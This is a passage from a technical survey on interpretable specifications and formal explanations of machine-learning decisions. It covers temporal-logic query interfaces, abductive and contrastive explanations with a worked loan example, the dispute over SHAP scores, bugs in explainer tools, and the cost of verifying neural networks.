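The menus were a response to early trials, in which people typed requests in their own words. Many requests were too vague to translate, such as one about a frog in another game that "takes time before jumping on a log". Menus prevent this problem but limit what people can ask. The highway version allows 30,000 queries, but none about speed, which several users wanted to ask about.

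In the first of two experiments, in 2022, Amitai and colleagues recruited 40 people online and excluded two who finished suspiciously fast. After about ten minutes of training, participants matched queries with video clips or written descriptions. Each of the six questions had four options, so guessing would score 25%. Participants did better than that on every question and scored about 90% on four of them. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of", or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

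These scores are much higher than those for judging STL specifications, but the task was much easier. Participants only had to recognise which of four options matched a short query, not work out everything the query allowed. The experiment shows that people without training can use a small part of temporal logic when the interface hides the notation and limits the choices.

The second experiment tested whether this helped people find a fault. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, then started trying to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning had to work out what triggered the change. Eight used the query system, and five watched clips that a program called HIGHLIGHTS had selected as important. Answers earned between 0 and 3 points, with 3 for the exact trigger.

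Four of the eight students with the query system gave the exact trigger as their final answer, compared with one of the five who watched selected clips. The first group's average score rose from 1.0 for initial hypotheses to 1.9 for final answers, while the second group's fell from 2.0 to 1.4. The scoring may explain part of that fall, because a student could initially earn 2 points by including the right trigger in a list of guesses but had to choose a single answer at the end. The results are weak evidence that the query system improves accuracy, because there were so few students and one of the researchers sat beside each of them.

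How the students worked is more informative. Six of the eight with the query system revised their hypotheses after looking for clips to test them. Only one of the five in the other group did so, and several complained that they could not find clips to confirm or refute their ideas. One student with the query system suspected lane 2 alone, asked for clips of the car there, and quickly ruled the idea out. Most participants in the game experiments apparently failed to search for counterexamples like this in their heads.

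However, the clips come from recorded runs and prove nothing about other runs. If a user of the warehouse robots asked for clips in which a robot was near a person but away from the yellow stripes, the system would find none, because people there stood only at marked stations. The user would not learn what the robot does in that situation, but might notice that no one had observed the situation.

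### Putting formulas into English

Writing specifications in restricted English, with a fixed set of sentence patterns that each correspond to a formula, can also help readers. *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic* (Czepa and Zdun, 2020) reports two controlled experiments with 216 participants, who understood such patterns better than linear temporal logic (LTL). A language for monitoring streams of events was easier to understand than LTL but harder than the patterns.

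Henkel, Hauff and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, tested how well people understand a set of patterns that engineers use to write requirements in the car industry. They showed 36 people, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers, a sentence and a diagram of how some signals changed over time, and asked whether the behaviour satisfied the sentence. Guessing would give a score of 50%. The 26 people with no training in the patterns answered 75% of the questions correctly, and the 10 with some training answered 79%, not a significant difference. Experience in formal logic was strongly correlated with the score (0.65), while experience in requirements engineering was not a reliable predictor.

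The averages hide some phrases that almost everyone misread. One pattern is worded "once R becomes satisfied, it holds for at least" a certain time. It is unclear whether this rule applies if R is already true at the start, and only 14% of the answers were correct on one of the pattern's four diagrams.

The designers of the language had also mistakenly given one phrase two meanings. In one pattern, "R holds after at most d seconds" meant that R must stay true from then on. When the same words followed an "if", they meant only that R must be true for some time. Henkel and colleagues noticed this while preparing the study and left it in to see how people would interpret it. The formula behind each sentence gives it one exact meaning for the computer, but a reader may still interpret the words differently.

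Large language models can describe formulas more flexibly than fixed patterns allow. Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025), in *Augmenting, Not Replacing*, taught students LTL and had them interpret formulas with and without descriptions written by a language model. They then used what they learned in the classroom to improve their instructions to the model. Comparing interpretations with and without descriptions is a good way to test whether paraphrases help, and the 25 papers on interpretability lacked this kind of test.

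Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, used language models to write the formulas as well. They had six models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, translate 15 requirements from real software documents five times each, then checked the 450 resulting formulas by hand. They concluded that such models are good enough to help engineers write specifications, even when the models haven't been specially trained for the task. Each formula came with a short explanation that matched phrases in the requirement to parts of the formula, so that people without training in logic could judge whether the translation was right. The main research questions were how accurate and consistent the models were, not whether these readers would notice a mistake.

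One reason to test this is that when the same model writes the formula and the explanation, the explanation may describe what the model was asked to express instead of what the formula means. Suppose a model translates "the robot must stop whenever it is near a person" as near → X stopped, leaving out "always", and then explains that the robot stops at the next step whenever it is near someone. A reader who compares this explanation with the original requirement will see that they match and approve a formula that covers only the first moment of the run.

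Newcomb and Ochoa discuss two tools that could make such errors easier to catch. NL2Spec has a language model match fragments of the requirement to fragments of the formula, and lets the user correct them one at a time. ltl2timeline draws a timeline from the formula itself. For the faulty translation, the timeline should place a condition only at the start of the run, which would contradict the model's explanation. A person would still have to notice from the timeline that something was missing.

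## What does a logic-based explanation of one decision guarantee?

A reader judging a whole specification has to consider every behaviour it allows, but someone who asks why a bank approved one loan has a narrower question. Since about 2018, researchers have answered such questions by proving that a few facts about the input guarantee the decision, whatever the other facts are.

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a high income and also a stable job or a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the applicant cannot). As a formula, the rule is income ∧ (job ∨ guarantor). One applicant has all three, and the bank approves the loan. Anyone can check the results for this rule by hand, but the same definitions apply to a neural network.

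### Two questions about one loan

An abductive explanation answers the question "why this decision?" It is a minimal set of input features whose values alone guarantee the decision, whatever permitted values the others take. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, writes κ for the classifier and v for the input. A set X of features is sufficient if:

for every permitted input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v).

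A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature from it destroys the guarantee.

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why not a different decision?" It is a minimal set of features that can change the decision if they vary while the others keep their values. A set Y can change the decision if:

for some permitted input x, xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v).

The applicant's approval has two contrastive explanations. One is {income}, because the bank would refuse the same person with a low income. The other is {job, guarantor}, because the bank would refuse the same person with neither a job nor a guarantor. {job} alone is not a contrastive explanation, because the guarantor would still secure the loan.

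To find an abductive explanation, a program can start with all the facts and try to drop them one at a time. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, describe this procedure for a learned model. The program translates the model into logical formulas. Then, for each fact, it uses a solver to search for an input that shares the other remaining facts but receives a different decision. The program keeps the fact if the solver finds such an input, and drops it permanently if the solver proves that none exists.

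| Fact to drop | Refused applicant who shares the remaining facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| income | low income, job, guarantor | keep income |
| job | none | drop job |
| guarantor | high income, no job, no guarantor | keep guarantor |

The result is {income, guarantor}. If the program tries to drop the guarantor before the job, it finds {income, job} instead. These are the only two abductive explanations. One pass is enough because fixing more facts can never break a guarantee. If the program couldn't drop income while job and guarantor were both fixed, it can't drop it later with fewer facts fixed.

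*Formal Abductive Explanations for Navigating Mental Health Help-Seeking and Diversity* (Sonna, Momo and Grastien, 2026) applies this procedure to a small neural network that predicts from 19 yes-or-no answers whether someone in the technology industry has sought mental health treatment. Even with a network this small, the explanation for one person was fairly long. The program kept eight of the 19 answers, including a family history of mental illness and being comfortable discussing mental health with coworkers.

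### How the two kinds of explanation determine each other

A set "hits" a family of sets if it shares at least one member with each of them. Income alone hits both abductive explanations, {income, job} and {income, guarantor}, and so do job and guarantor together. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {income} and {job, guarantor}, which are the contrastive explanations. Conversely, a set that hits both contrastive explanations must contain income and at least one of job and guarantor, so the minimal hitting sets are the abductive explanations again.

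Marques-Silva notes that this holds for every classifier. The result builds on Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. It holds because fixing a set of facts guarantees the decision only if it blocks every way of changing that decision. Each contrastive explanation is one minimal way of changing the decision, and fixing any of its members blocks that change. For a rule that applies directly to the inputs, the contrastive explanations are also the actual causes of the decision under Halpern's 2015 definition.

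The duality helps programs list explanations and can also clarify what a test measures. Sonna and colleagues followed the computer scientist Adnan Darwiche in calling a decision biased if every abductive explanation for it includes a protected feature. They treated gender, recorded as male or not male, as protected. By this definition, 393 of the network's 1,257 predictions were biased and 864 were not.

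If every abductive explanation includes gender, then {gender} is a hitting set for those explanations and therefore a contrastive explanation. The 393 biased predictions are therefore exactly those that would flip if only the recorded gender changed. An auditor could find them without a solver by changing the recorded gender and rerunning the network.

The definition can also miss a decision in which gender played a part. Suppose a bank accepts being a man as a substitute for a stable job, so its rule is income ∧ (job ∨ man). For a man with a high income and a job, {income, job} is an abductive explanation without gender, so his approval counts as unbiased. The rule as a whole would still count as biased, because a man with a high income but no job would be refused if he were a woman.

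### What the guarantee covers

An abductive explanation guarantees that every permitted input with the feature values it lists receives the same decision. If the explanation is {income, job}, the bank will never refuse anyone with a high income and a stable job. The guarantee covers future applicants as well as past ones, however much their other circumstances differ. Local robustness, by contrast, allows every feature to change, but only slightly.

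Many popular explanation methods give no such guarantee. For example, the "anchors" behind the temporal-logic explanations of single decisions are rules that only have to hold for most sampled inputs. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) mentions a case where a method without guarantees produced an explanation that was consistent with both an approved and a declined bank loan. An applicant given this explanation would not learn what separated the two outcomes. An abductive explanation can't have this defect if the program that produced it works correctly.

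However, an abductive explanation can mislead in other ways. If the bank tells the applicant only that a high income and a stable job were sufficient, the applicant may conclude that losing the job would have meant a refusal. That is false, because the applicant also had a guarantor, and {income, guarantor} is an equally valid explanation. The order in which the program tried to drop the facts determined which of the two explanations it found.

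Both explanations here contain two facts, so asking for the smallest one doesn't settle which the bank should disclose, though it would in other cases. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) distinguishes subset-minimal explanations, which stop being explanations if any feature is removed, from cardinally minimal ones, which contain as few features as possible. If the bank also approved anyone with large savings, and the applicant had those too, {savings} would be the smallest explanation. But {income, job} would still be subset-minimal, so a bank that only had to give a subset-minimal explanation could disclose whichever it preferred.

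Even a complete list of explanations describes only how decisions depend on inputs. If a lookup table, a neural network and a clerk with a rulebook all make the same decision for every permitted applicant, they have the same abductive and contrastive explanations. An engineer could not learn from these explanations which weights to change to repair the network, and an applicant could not learn why the bank cares about guarantors.

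The guarantee also covers only the decision, not the model's confidence in it. Suppose a model approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 50%. It gives this applicant 97%, but would give only 51% to someone with the same income and job but no guarantor. The explanation {income, job} is correct, but it also covers people the model barely approves. Chagas and colleagues compute the lowest confidence among all inputs an explanation covers, and let the user set a minimum. With a minimum of 90%, the explanation would have to include the guarantor. In their experiments with boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, ordinary explanations often guaranteed much less confidence than the model had in the original decision. Raising the minimum made the explanations only modestly longer.

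### Which inputs count as possible?

Every guarantee so far has depended on which inputs are permitted. Suppose the bank's application form accepts only people who have a job or a guarantor. The rule, the applicant and the decision stay the same, but income alone now suffices, because a high-income applicant with neither a job nor a guarantor is no longer permitted. {income} is now the only abductive explanation and the only contrastive one.

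This dependence also affects the two warehouse robots, one of which stops for people and the other for yellow floor markings. In the engineer's model, a person is nearby exactly when a marking is. If only the two combinations that fit this model count as possible, {person} and {marking} each explain why either robot stopped. If all four combinations count, {person} is the only explanation for the first robot and {marking} the only one for the second. Permitting more inputs therefore makes these explanations more informative.

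In other cases, a wide range of inputs makes explanations worse. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) points out that a solver normally checks every combination of feature values, including combinations that never occur in practice. An explanation then has to rule those out too, which makes it longer and harder to interpret. The paper proposes adding background knowledge, such as the fact that nobody is both a child and retired, so that the solver ignores impossible inputs.

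Whether this is safe depends on the source of the knowledge. A bank can enforce a rule about its own application form, but if an analyst has only observed that every past applicant had a job or a guarantor, the first applicant with neither will make the explanation {income} false. The choice also depends on the purpose of the explanation. Someone explaining a decision to a customer has good reason to leave out impossible cases, while someone looking for hidden dependencies, as in the robot example, should keep the unlikely ones.

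Some tools avoid the question by considering only a sample of inputs, such as the training data. A sample-based abductive explanation guarantees that no input in the sample shares the listed values but receives a different decision. A computer can check this quickly without access to the model's internals. But if the sample includes telephone numbers and nobody else in it has this applicant's number, the number alone is a valid explanation, even though the bank's rule ignores telephone numbers.

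### Small changes and likely cases

A distance-restricted abductive explanation also limits the permitted inputs, guaranteeing the decision only for those that share the listed values and lie within a chosen distance of the original. If at most one fact about the loan applicant may change, {income} is sufficient, because losing only the job or only the guarantor would not change the decision.

For an image, such an explanation is a set of pixels that, if left unchanged, guarantee the same classification when each of the other pixels changes by at most ε. If the network is locally robust at that image and distance, the empty set is sufficient. A pixel that the explanation leaves out may still matter for larger changes. According to Marques-Silva, researchers turned to this version because they had made little progress since 2019 in computing unrestricted explanations for neural networks.

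A probabilistic explanation tolerates exceptions anywhere in the input space if they are rare enough. Bassan and colleagues call a set S of features δ-sufficient for an input x if

Pr(f(z) = f(x) | z shares x's values on S) ≥ δ,

where f is the classifier and z is an input drawn at random from a chosen distribution. Setting δ to 1 requires certainty. For the loan, suppose that each of the three facts is independently true of half of all applicants. Among applicants with a high income, three quarters have a job, a guarantor or both, so {income} is 0.75-sufficient for the approval. If more people had guarantors, the same explanation would have a higher probability, even though the bank's rule had not changed.

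The probabilistic version lacks the property that made the deletion procedure reliable. For example, a bank refuses an applicant because of their low income, even though they have a job and a guarantor. The bank refuses 62.5% of all applicants but only 50% of those with a job, so fixing the true fact that this applicant has a job makes the refusal less likely.

Suppose the threshold is 60% and the program tries to drop income first. Half of the people with a job and a guarantor have a high income, so dropping income would lower the probability of a refusal to 50%, and the program keeps it. The program then drops the other two facts and returns {income}. But this explanation is not minimal, because the empty set already meets the threshold. From the minimal explanation, the applicant would learn only that the bank refuses most people, which suggests that a minimal explanation is not always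 the best one. Bassan and colleagues report that finding a minimal probabilistic explanation of one decision is NP-hard even for a decision tree.

Bassan and colleagues also study global explanations, which cover the classifier's decisions in general. A set of features is globally sufficient if, for every input, their values determine the decision. For the loan rule, only the full set of three qualifies, because each feature can change the decision for some applicant. A probabilistic version averages over inputs instead. Two random applicants with the same income level receive the same decision about 81% of the time, so income is globally sufficient at a threshold of 0.8. Bassan and colleagues prove that fixing another feature never lowers this average, so the simple deletion procedure works again.

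### From single values to regions

An abductive explanation fixes each listed feature at its exact value. This is not a problem for yes-or-no facts, but if the bank records income in euros, the explanation might be that an income of exactly €60,000 and a stable job guarantee approval. That guarantee would not cover someone who earns €60,001.

In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) object that such explanations cover regions with no volume and cannot express relationships between features. They define a space explanation as any formula over the inputs that guarantees the class. The formula could be "income is above €40,000", or a relationship such as "income is at least three times the annual repayments".

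One way to compute an explanation starts with two statements that cannot both be true. The first is that the input has exactly the values of, for example, a particular patient. The second combines a description of the network with the claim that it assigns a different class from the one it gave that patient. A solver proves the contradiction, and Craig interpolation extracts a third formula from the proof, which serves as the explanation. This formula follows from the first statement, contradicts the second, and mentions only the variables they share, which are the input features. It therefore covers the patient and excludes every input that the network classifies differently.

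Labbaf and colleagues tested this on a network with 13 inputs and 50 hidden neurons that predicts the risk of a heart attack. Ordinary abductive explanations left an average of 38% of the features free. Interpolation took about 0.04 seconds to produce each region, and no feature had to keep its exact value, but a typical formula contained 51 inequalities. For one version of the method, removing redundant parts cut the average to about four inequalities but took 17 seconds. This thorough reduction did not finish within two hours for the two larger networks.

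The longer formulas cover more cases, but a patient who wants to know why a network predicted a high risk would probably struggle with 51 inequalities. The participants who judged specifications for capture the flag had difficulty with much shorter formulas.

### The dispute with SHAP

The most widely used explanation tools give each feature a score instead of selecting a sufficient set. The best known is SHAP, which applies the Shapley value to the features of an input. It defines the value of a set of features as the average output when those features keep their actual values and the others vary. A feature's score is the average change in the set's value when that feature is added, over all possible orders of adding features. The scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output (*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real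 World*, 2026).

For the loan, count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and suppose again that each fact is true of half of all applicants. The average output is 3/8. Income gets a score of 11/24, and job and guarantor get 1/12 each. The scores add up to 5/8, the difference between this applicant's output of 1 and the average. Here the scores agree with the logical analysis, in which income appears in both abductive explanations, while job and guarantor appear in one each.

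They can also disagree sharply. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) discusses a small classifier with three features and the classes 0, 1, 4 and 7. The class is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. Otherwise the other two features determine it. For the input (1, 1, 2), the classifier returns class 1, and the only abductive explanation is {feature 1}. Features 2 and 3 are irrelevant in the technical sense that they appear in no abductive explanation and, by duality, in no contrastive one.

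The table shows how SHAP scores feature 1.

| Features already fixed | Average output | After fixing feature 1 | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 17/12 | 1 | −5/12 | 1/3 |
| feature 2 | 5/3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/6 |
| feature 3 | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/6 |
| features 2 and 3 | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/3 |

The weighted changes cancel, so the only relevant feature scores 0. Irrelevant feature 2 scores about 0.08, and irrelevant feature 3 scores −0.5, the largest score in absolute value. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that SHAP scores can mislead people who use them to make decisions. They also describe models with continuous outputs in which the relevant feature scores 0, so the problem is not limited to models whose classes are numbered arbitrarily.

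A defender of SHAP can reply that the two methods define importance differently. Feature 3 is irrelevant once feature 1 is fixed, but someone who knows only that feature 3 has the value 2 should expect a lower output than average, and the score of −0.5 reflects that. *Null importance* (2026) argues more generally that the meaning of a zero score depends entirely on how one defines the value of a set of features.

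Part of the disagreement in this example comes from treating class labels as quantities. The numbers only name the classes, yet renumbering the classes would change the scores. Suppose an analyst instead uses SHAP to explain whether the output is class 1, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The output is class 1 exactly when feature 1 has the value 1, so feature 1 gets a score of 1/2 and the others get 0, which agrees with the logical analysis. But this change does not remove every conflict. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) includes a case with a prediction of 0 in which an irrelevant feature still gets a positive score.

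Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the reply about different definitions in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023). They answer that researchers justified SHAP-style scores by saying that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0. It is therefore understandable that users take the scores as measures of influence on the decision being explained.

This is a fair objection to how people describe the scores, but it does not show that SHAP breaks its own rule. The rule gives a score of 0 to a feature that does not change the value of any set. Feature 3 changes the value of some sets, because it affects the output when feature 1 is free to vary. The rule also does not imply that every feature with a score of 0 lacks influence. Marques-Silva himself attributes the flaw to the way SHAP defines the value of a set, not to the Shapley value.

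Users of SHAP also disagree about that definition. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts an interventional version, which shows how the output would change if a feature were set to another value, with a conditional version, which shows how observing the feature changes the expected output. The two coincide if the features are independent but can differ widely otherwise. Some researchers object that the interventional version evaluates models on inputs that never occur, which is also a common complaint about abductive explanations. Even after choosing a version, a user may get different scores from repeated runs because SHAP estimates the averages from a limited set of background data (*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, 2026).

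Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley value but giving a set of features the value 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 otherwise. In their example, feature 1 then gets 1 and the others get 0. For the loan, income gets 2/3 and the other two facts get 1/6 each. A feature scores 0 under this definition exactly when it is irrelevant. However, *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifiers, so no score that always identifies irrelevant features can be easy to compute for all of them.

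Their tool, nuSHAP, therefore estimates the scores, and for complex models it checks sufficiency only on a sample. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers, but below 0.25 for six datasets and 0 for images of handwritten digits. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the iris data but reasonable for the images. The choice of definition therefore matters in practice, but the comparison can't show which ranking is better because the two tools measure different things.

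*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should define the problem an explanation is meant to solve, then judge the method by whether it solves that problem. By that standard, someone who wants to know which facts secured the loan should use an abductive explanation, and a SHAP score of 0 would be a poor reason to ignore a feature. But a sufficient set does not show why a predicted house price is €50,000 above average, or how much each feature contributed.

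Three studies cited by Bassan and colleagues provide some evidence that people predict a model's behaviour better from sufficient or contrastive sets than from scores. One of them introduced anchors, so it tested rules that had no formal guarantee. The benefit may therefore come more from seeing a short list of conditions than from the proof behind it.

### Errors in the tools

In 2025 Huang, Izza and colleagues tested PyXAI, a tool that explains decision trees and groups of them, and reported many explanations that were incorrect or not minimal. PyXAI's developers confirm one bug and dispute most of the other findings in *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”*.

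The bug affected random forests, in which many trees vote on the class. PyXAI used the wrong rule to break tied votes, so some explanations it presented as guaranteed were false. The developers say such cases were not very frequent, and they have fixed the error.

They attribute most of the other discrepancies to a difference in definitions. In their example, a model recommends a medication for patients older than 5 who are either unvaccinated or no older than 30. The patient is 25 and unvaccinated. Under Huang and colleagues' definition, an explanation is a set of input values, so the only abductive explanation is "age = 25". PyXAI uses conditions that appear in the model, which gives two explanations, "older than 5 and not older than 30" and "older than 5 and unvaccinated". The second is minimal as a set of conditions, though it looks redundant to someone who expects a set of input values,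 since age alone is sufficient.

The developers argue that conditions are more useful than specific values for finding mistakes. A doctor might accept "age = 25" without question, but one who knows that children must not take the medication would notice that "older than 5" admits a six-year-old. Conditions also make contrastive explanations more useful. "Change the age" is correct for this patient, but changing it from 25 to 26 would not change the decision. A condition such as "5 or younger" shows which change would.

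The remaining discrepancies also involve the permitted inputs. PyXAI treats "older than 5" and "older than 30" as separate conditions, so it needs a list of the logical connections between them, for example, that anyone older than 30 is also older than 5. Without the list, an explanation may be based on a person who is older than 30 but not older than 5. The developers report that some of the incorrect contrastive explanations disappear when the tool uses the list.

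Contrastive explanations are easy to check independently because the tool can supply the altered input, and anyone can run the model on it to see whether the decision changes. An abductive explanation covers every input that shares certain values, so checking it requires the solver's proof or a new search. Marques-Silva mentions work on certifying explanation tools for this reason. Even so, if a tool encodes the wrong rule for tied votes in a random forest, the solver can produce a valid proof about a different forest from the one in use.

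## How large a network can be explained with proof?

Finding an abductive explanation for the loan took three solver calls, one for each fact about the applicant. A small greyscale image with 784 pixels takes 784 calls, and each call must check a neural network instead of a one-line rule. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, applied the procedure to image classifiers, using a neural network verifier as the solver. Their program leaves a pixel out of the explanation if the verifier proves that the decision cannot change when that pixel and all those already left out vary by at most ε.

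The total running time is the number of calls multiplied by the time per call. Researchers have found ways to make fewer calls, but a single call can take exponential time.

### Why a single call can take so long

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) traces the main hardness result to the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex. That paper used a problem called 3-SAT to prove that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. No known method is fast on all such formulas, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

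Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that turns 3-SAT formulas into networks. Each input is a number between 0 and 1 representing one variable. The clause "a or b or not c" fails only if a and b are 0 and c is 1. When all inputs are 0 or 1, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. A network can subtract one such penalty per clause from 1, so its output is 1 only if every clause holds. A second output excludes values between 0 and 1 by adding ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between.

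A verifier that determines whether the first output can reach 1 while the second stays at zero has also solved the formula, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would be fast on every 3-SAT formula. The benchmark's formulas have up to 100 variables. Its designer knows all the answers in advance, so the benchmark can also expose verifiers that give wrong answers.

### Finding the smallest explanation

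Bassan and colleagues summarise what theorists have proved about explanations. In the table, "fast" means the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

| Task | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| find a sufficient set with no superfluous feature | fast | one hard verification problem per feature |
| find the smallest sufficient set | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| find the smallest contrastive set | fast | NP-hard |

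The contrastive problem is easy for a tree because a program can go through the leaves that give a different decision, count how many features would have to change to reach each one, and keep the lowest count. Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder. Checking one candidate set is still fast, but each extra feature doubles the number of candidates.

For a neural network, even checking whether one candidate set of features guarantees the decision is hard. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains problems of the form "is there a set of features that, when held fixed, keeps the decision the same for all inputs?" Theorists believe such problems are harder than those in NP, because even a correct guess would be hard to confirm. Practical tools therefore look for a set from which no feature can be removed, and accept that a different, smaller set may exist.

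Averaged, global explanations, which describe a classifier as a whole, are easier to compute than explanations of single decisions. Bassan and colleagues prove that if a fixed dataset stands in for all possible inputs, a program can find in polynomial time a set of features with none superfluous, even for a neural network. It can also find a set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest. The program only has to run the network on combinations of recorded values, so the guarantee concerns averages over the dataset. For single decisions, the researchers prove that no comparable approximation is possible.

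### Bounding and splitting

The interval method, which was too loose for the toy network, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each neuron. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give another example of how this loses information. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which both lie between −2 and 2, and the next layer adds the two results. The interval method gives a range from −4 to 4. But x₂ cancels, so the sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2.

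A method called CROWN avoids this loss by expressing every bound as a linear formula in the original inputs. ReLU is not linear, so CROWN encloses it between straight lines. If the value x entering a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, the output is never above (x + 1)/2. For the toy network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the two upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add to 1. CROWN can therefore prove that the output stays below 1.5 without splitting the input range.

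The lines still leave gaps. At x = 0 the ReLU outputs 0, but the upper line allows 0.5, and such gaps can build up from layer to layer. Interval bounds deteriorate even faster. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used them in parts of several networks to save memory. The final bounds differed from CROWN's by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and by almost 800 in a six-layer one, which would probably make the six-layer bounds useless for deciding which class scores highest.

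When the bounds are too loose, a branch-and-bound verifier splits the problem into cases, often by whether the input to one ReLU is positive or negative. That ReLU is exactly linear in each case. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that a split may not tighten the bounds by itself, because the basic method bounds each neuron independently. An extension called β-CROWN solves this by including the input's assumed sign in the calculation.

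With 30 undecided ReLUs there may be more than a billion cases, though good bounds usually settle many of them early. A verifier that relies on bounds alone avoids checking these cases separately but often returns "unknown".

Memory also limits the size of network that can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with one very wide layer, whose weights took up about 4 gigabytes. Computing bounds for 2,048 inputs at once needed about 27 gigabytes. They completed a proof for an image classifier with 19 convolutional layers by storing the weights in pieces across two graphics processors. However, when the verifier splits cases, the adjustable slopes of the lines around each ReLU take up most of the memory, and this technique does not divide them.

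### Timeouts in an explanation

When a verifier reaches its time limit without an answer, the cautious choice is to keep the feature being tested in the explanation, because only a proof can justify freeing it. The explanation then still guarantees the decision, but may list features that have no effect.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small network that classifies breast tumours from nine features. It compares the usual method with one that treats timeouts separately.

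| Feature | Usual method | Method with a separate "unknown" group |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ to x₅ | proved free | proved free |
| x₆ | decision can change | decision can change |
| x₇ | timeout, so x₇ stays fixed | timeout, so x₇ is unknown and keeps varying |
| x₈ | proved free | decision can change |
| x₉ | timeout, so x₉ stays fixed | decision can change |

The usual explanation is {x₆, x₇, x₉}. Two of these features are included only because the verifier ran out of time, and a doctor reading the list could not tell which two. The other method returns four features in two groups. It labels x₇ "unknown" and labels x₆, x₈ and x₉ "counterfactual" because the verifier found inputs that change the decision when these features vary. The method lets x₇ keep varying, so the verifier can search more inputs and find ones that change the decision for x₈ and x₉.

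The longer explanation is more informative but includes an unnecessary feature, x₈. The usual method had already proved that x₈ can vary along with the first five features if x₇ stays fixed, so {x₆, x₇, x₉} is sufficient. This seems to conflict with De Palma and colleagues' definition, which requires that the verifier cannot free any single listed feature. The label "counterfactual" is therefore best read as meaning that the decision can change when the feature varies together with the freed and unknown ones.

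The problem is much worse in larger networks. De Palma and colleagues tested a network with about 230,000 ReLUs and 17.2 million parameters on three handwritten digits, with a limit of 60 seconds per call. The usual method took about four hours per image and kept an average of 452 pixels, or 58% of the image. It found no decision-changing inputs, so it kept all of those pixels because calls timed out. Their tool, FaVeX, which puts unknown pixels in a separate group, took 74 minutes and returned 207 counterfactual pixels and 249 unknown ones. In one example, they report that the counterfactual pixels point to a recognisable way of turning one digit into another, though they did not test whether readers see it.

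### What current tools can explain

The time that FaVeX needs grows quickly with the size of the network. The table gives its averages for handwritten digits.

| Network | ReLUs | Time per image | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| two layers of 10 neurons | 20 | 21 seconds | 100 |
| two layers of 50 neurons | 100 | 48 seconds | 100 |
| three-layer convolutional | about 25,000 | 10 minutes | 10 |
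| seven-layer convolutional | about 230,000 | 74 minutes | 3 |

These times are only roughly comparable, because the permitted changes differ and only the convolutional networks use the separate unknown group. For small colour photographs, the largest network took almost two hours per image.

FaVeX saves time by trying to free many pixels with one call and halving the group when that fails. Once a single pixel fails, it checks the remaining ones individually. It also starts each search for a decision-changing input from the input that came closest in the previous search, and varies only the newly added pixel. For a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs, these techniques cut the average time from 688 seconds to 30. They helped less for the largest network, where the time for handwritten digits fell from 133 minutes to 74.

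*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses approximate bounds to free whole groups of pixels at once. Pixels that are safe to free individually may not be safe to free together, just as the loan applicant could do without the job or the guarantor but not both. The method therefore calculates how much freeing each pixel could help each rival class in the worst case, and frees pixels only while the total for every rival class stays within that class's limit.

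In one example, the rivals have budgets of 10 and 20. Three features could add 2, 7 and 3 to the first rival's score and 8, 4 and 3 to the second's. The program can free the first and third features, which together use 5 of the first rival's budget and 11 of the second's. Freeing the second feature too would bring the first rival's total to 12, which exceeds its budget of 10, so that feature stays fixed. After each round, the program recomputes the bounds for a smaller range of changes, which often lets it free more features.

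Boumazouza and colleagues applied FAME to ResNet-2B, a network that classifies small colour photographs of 1,024 pixels. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed only about five pixels. Repeated rounds freed 476 on average, in about 32 minutes per image, which still left more than half of the image in the explanation. They report an average of only 241 freed pixels for the complete procedure, even though its extra step should only free more. The two averages may cover different sets of images.

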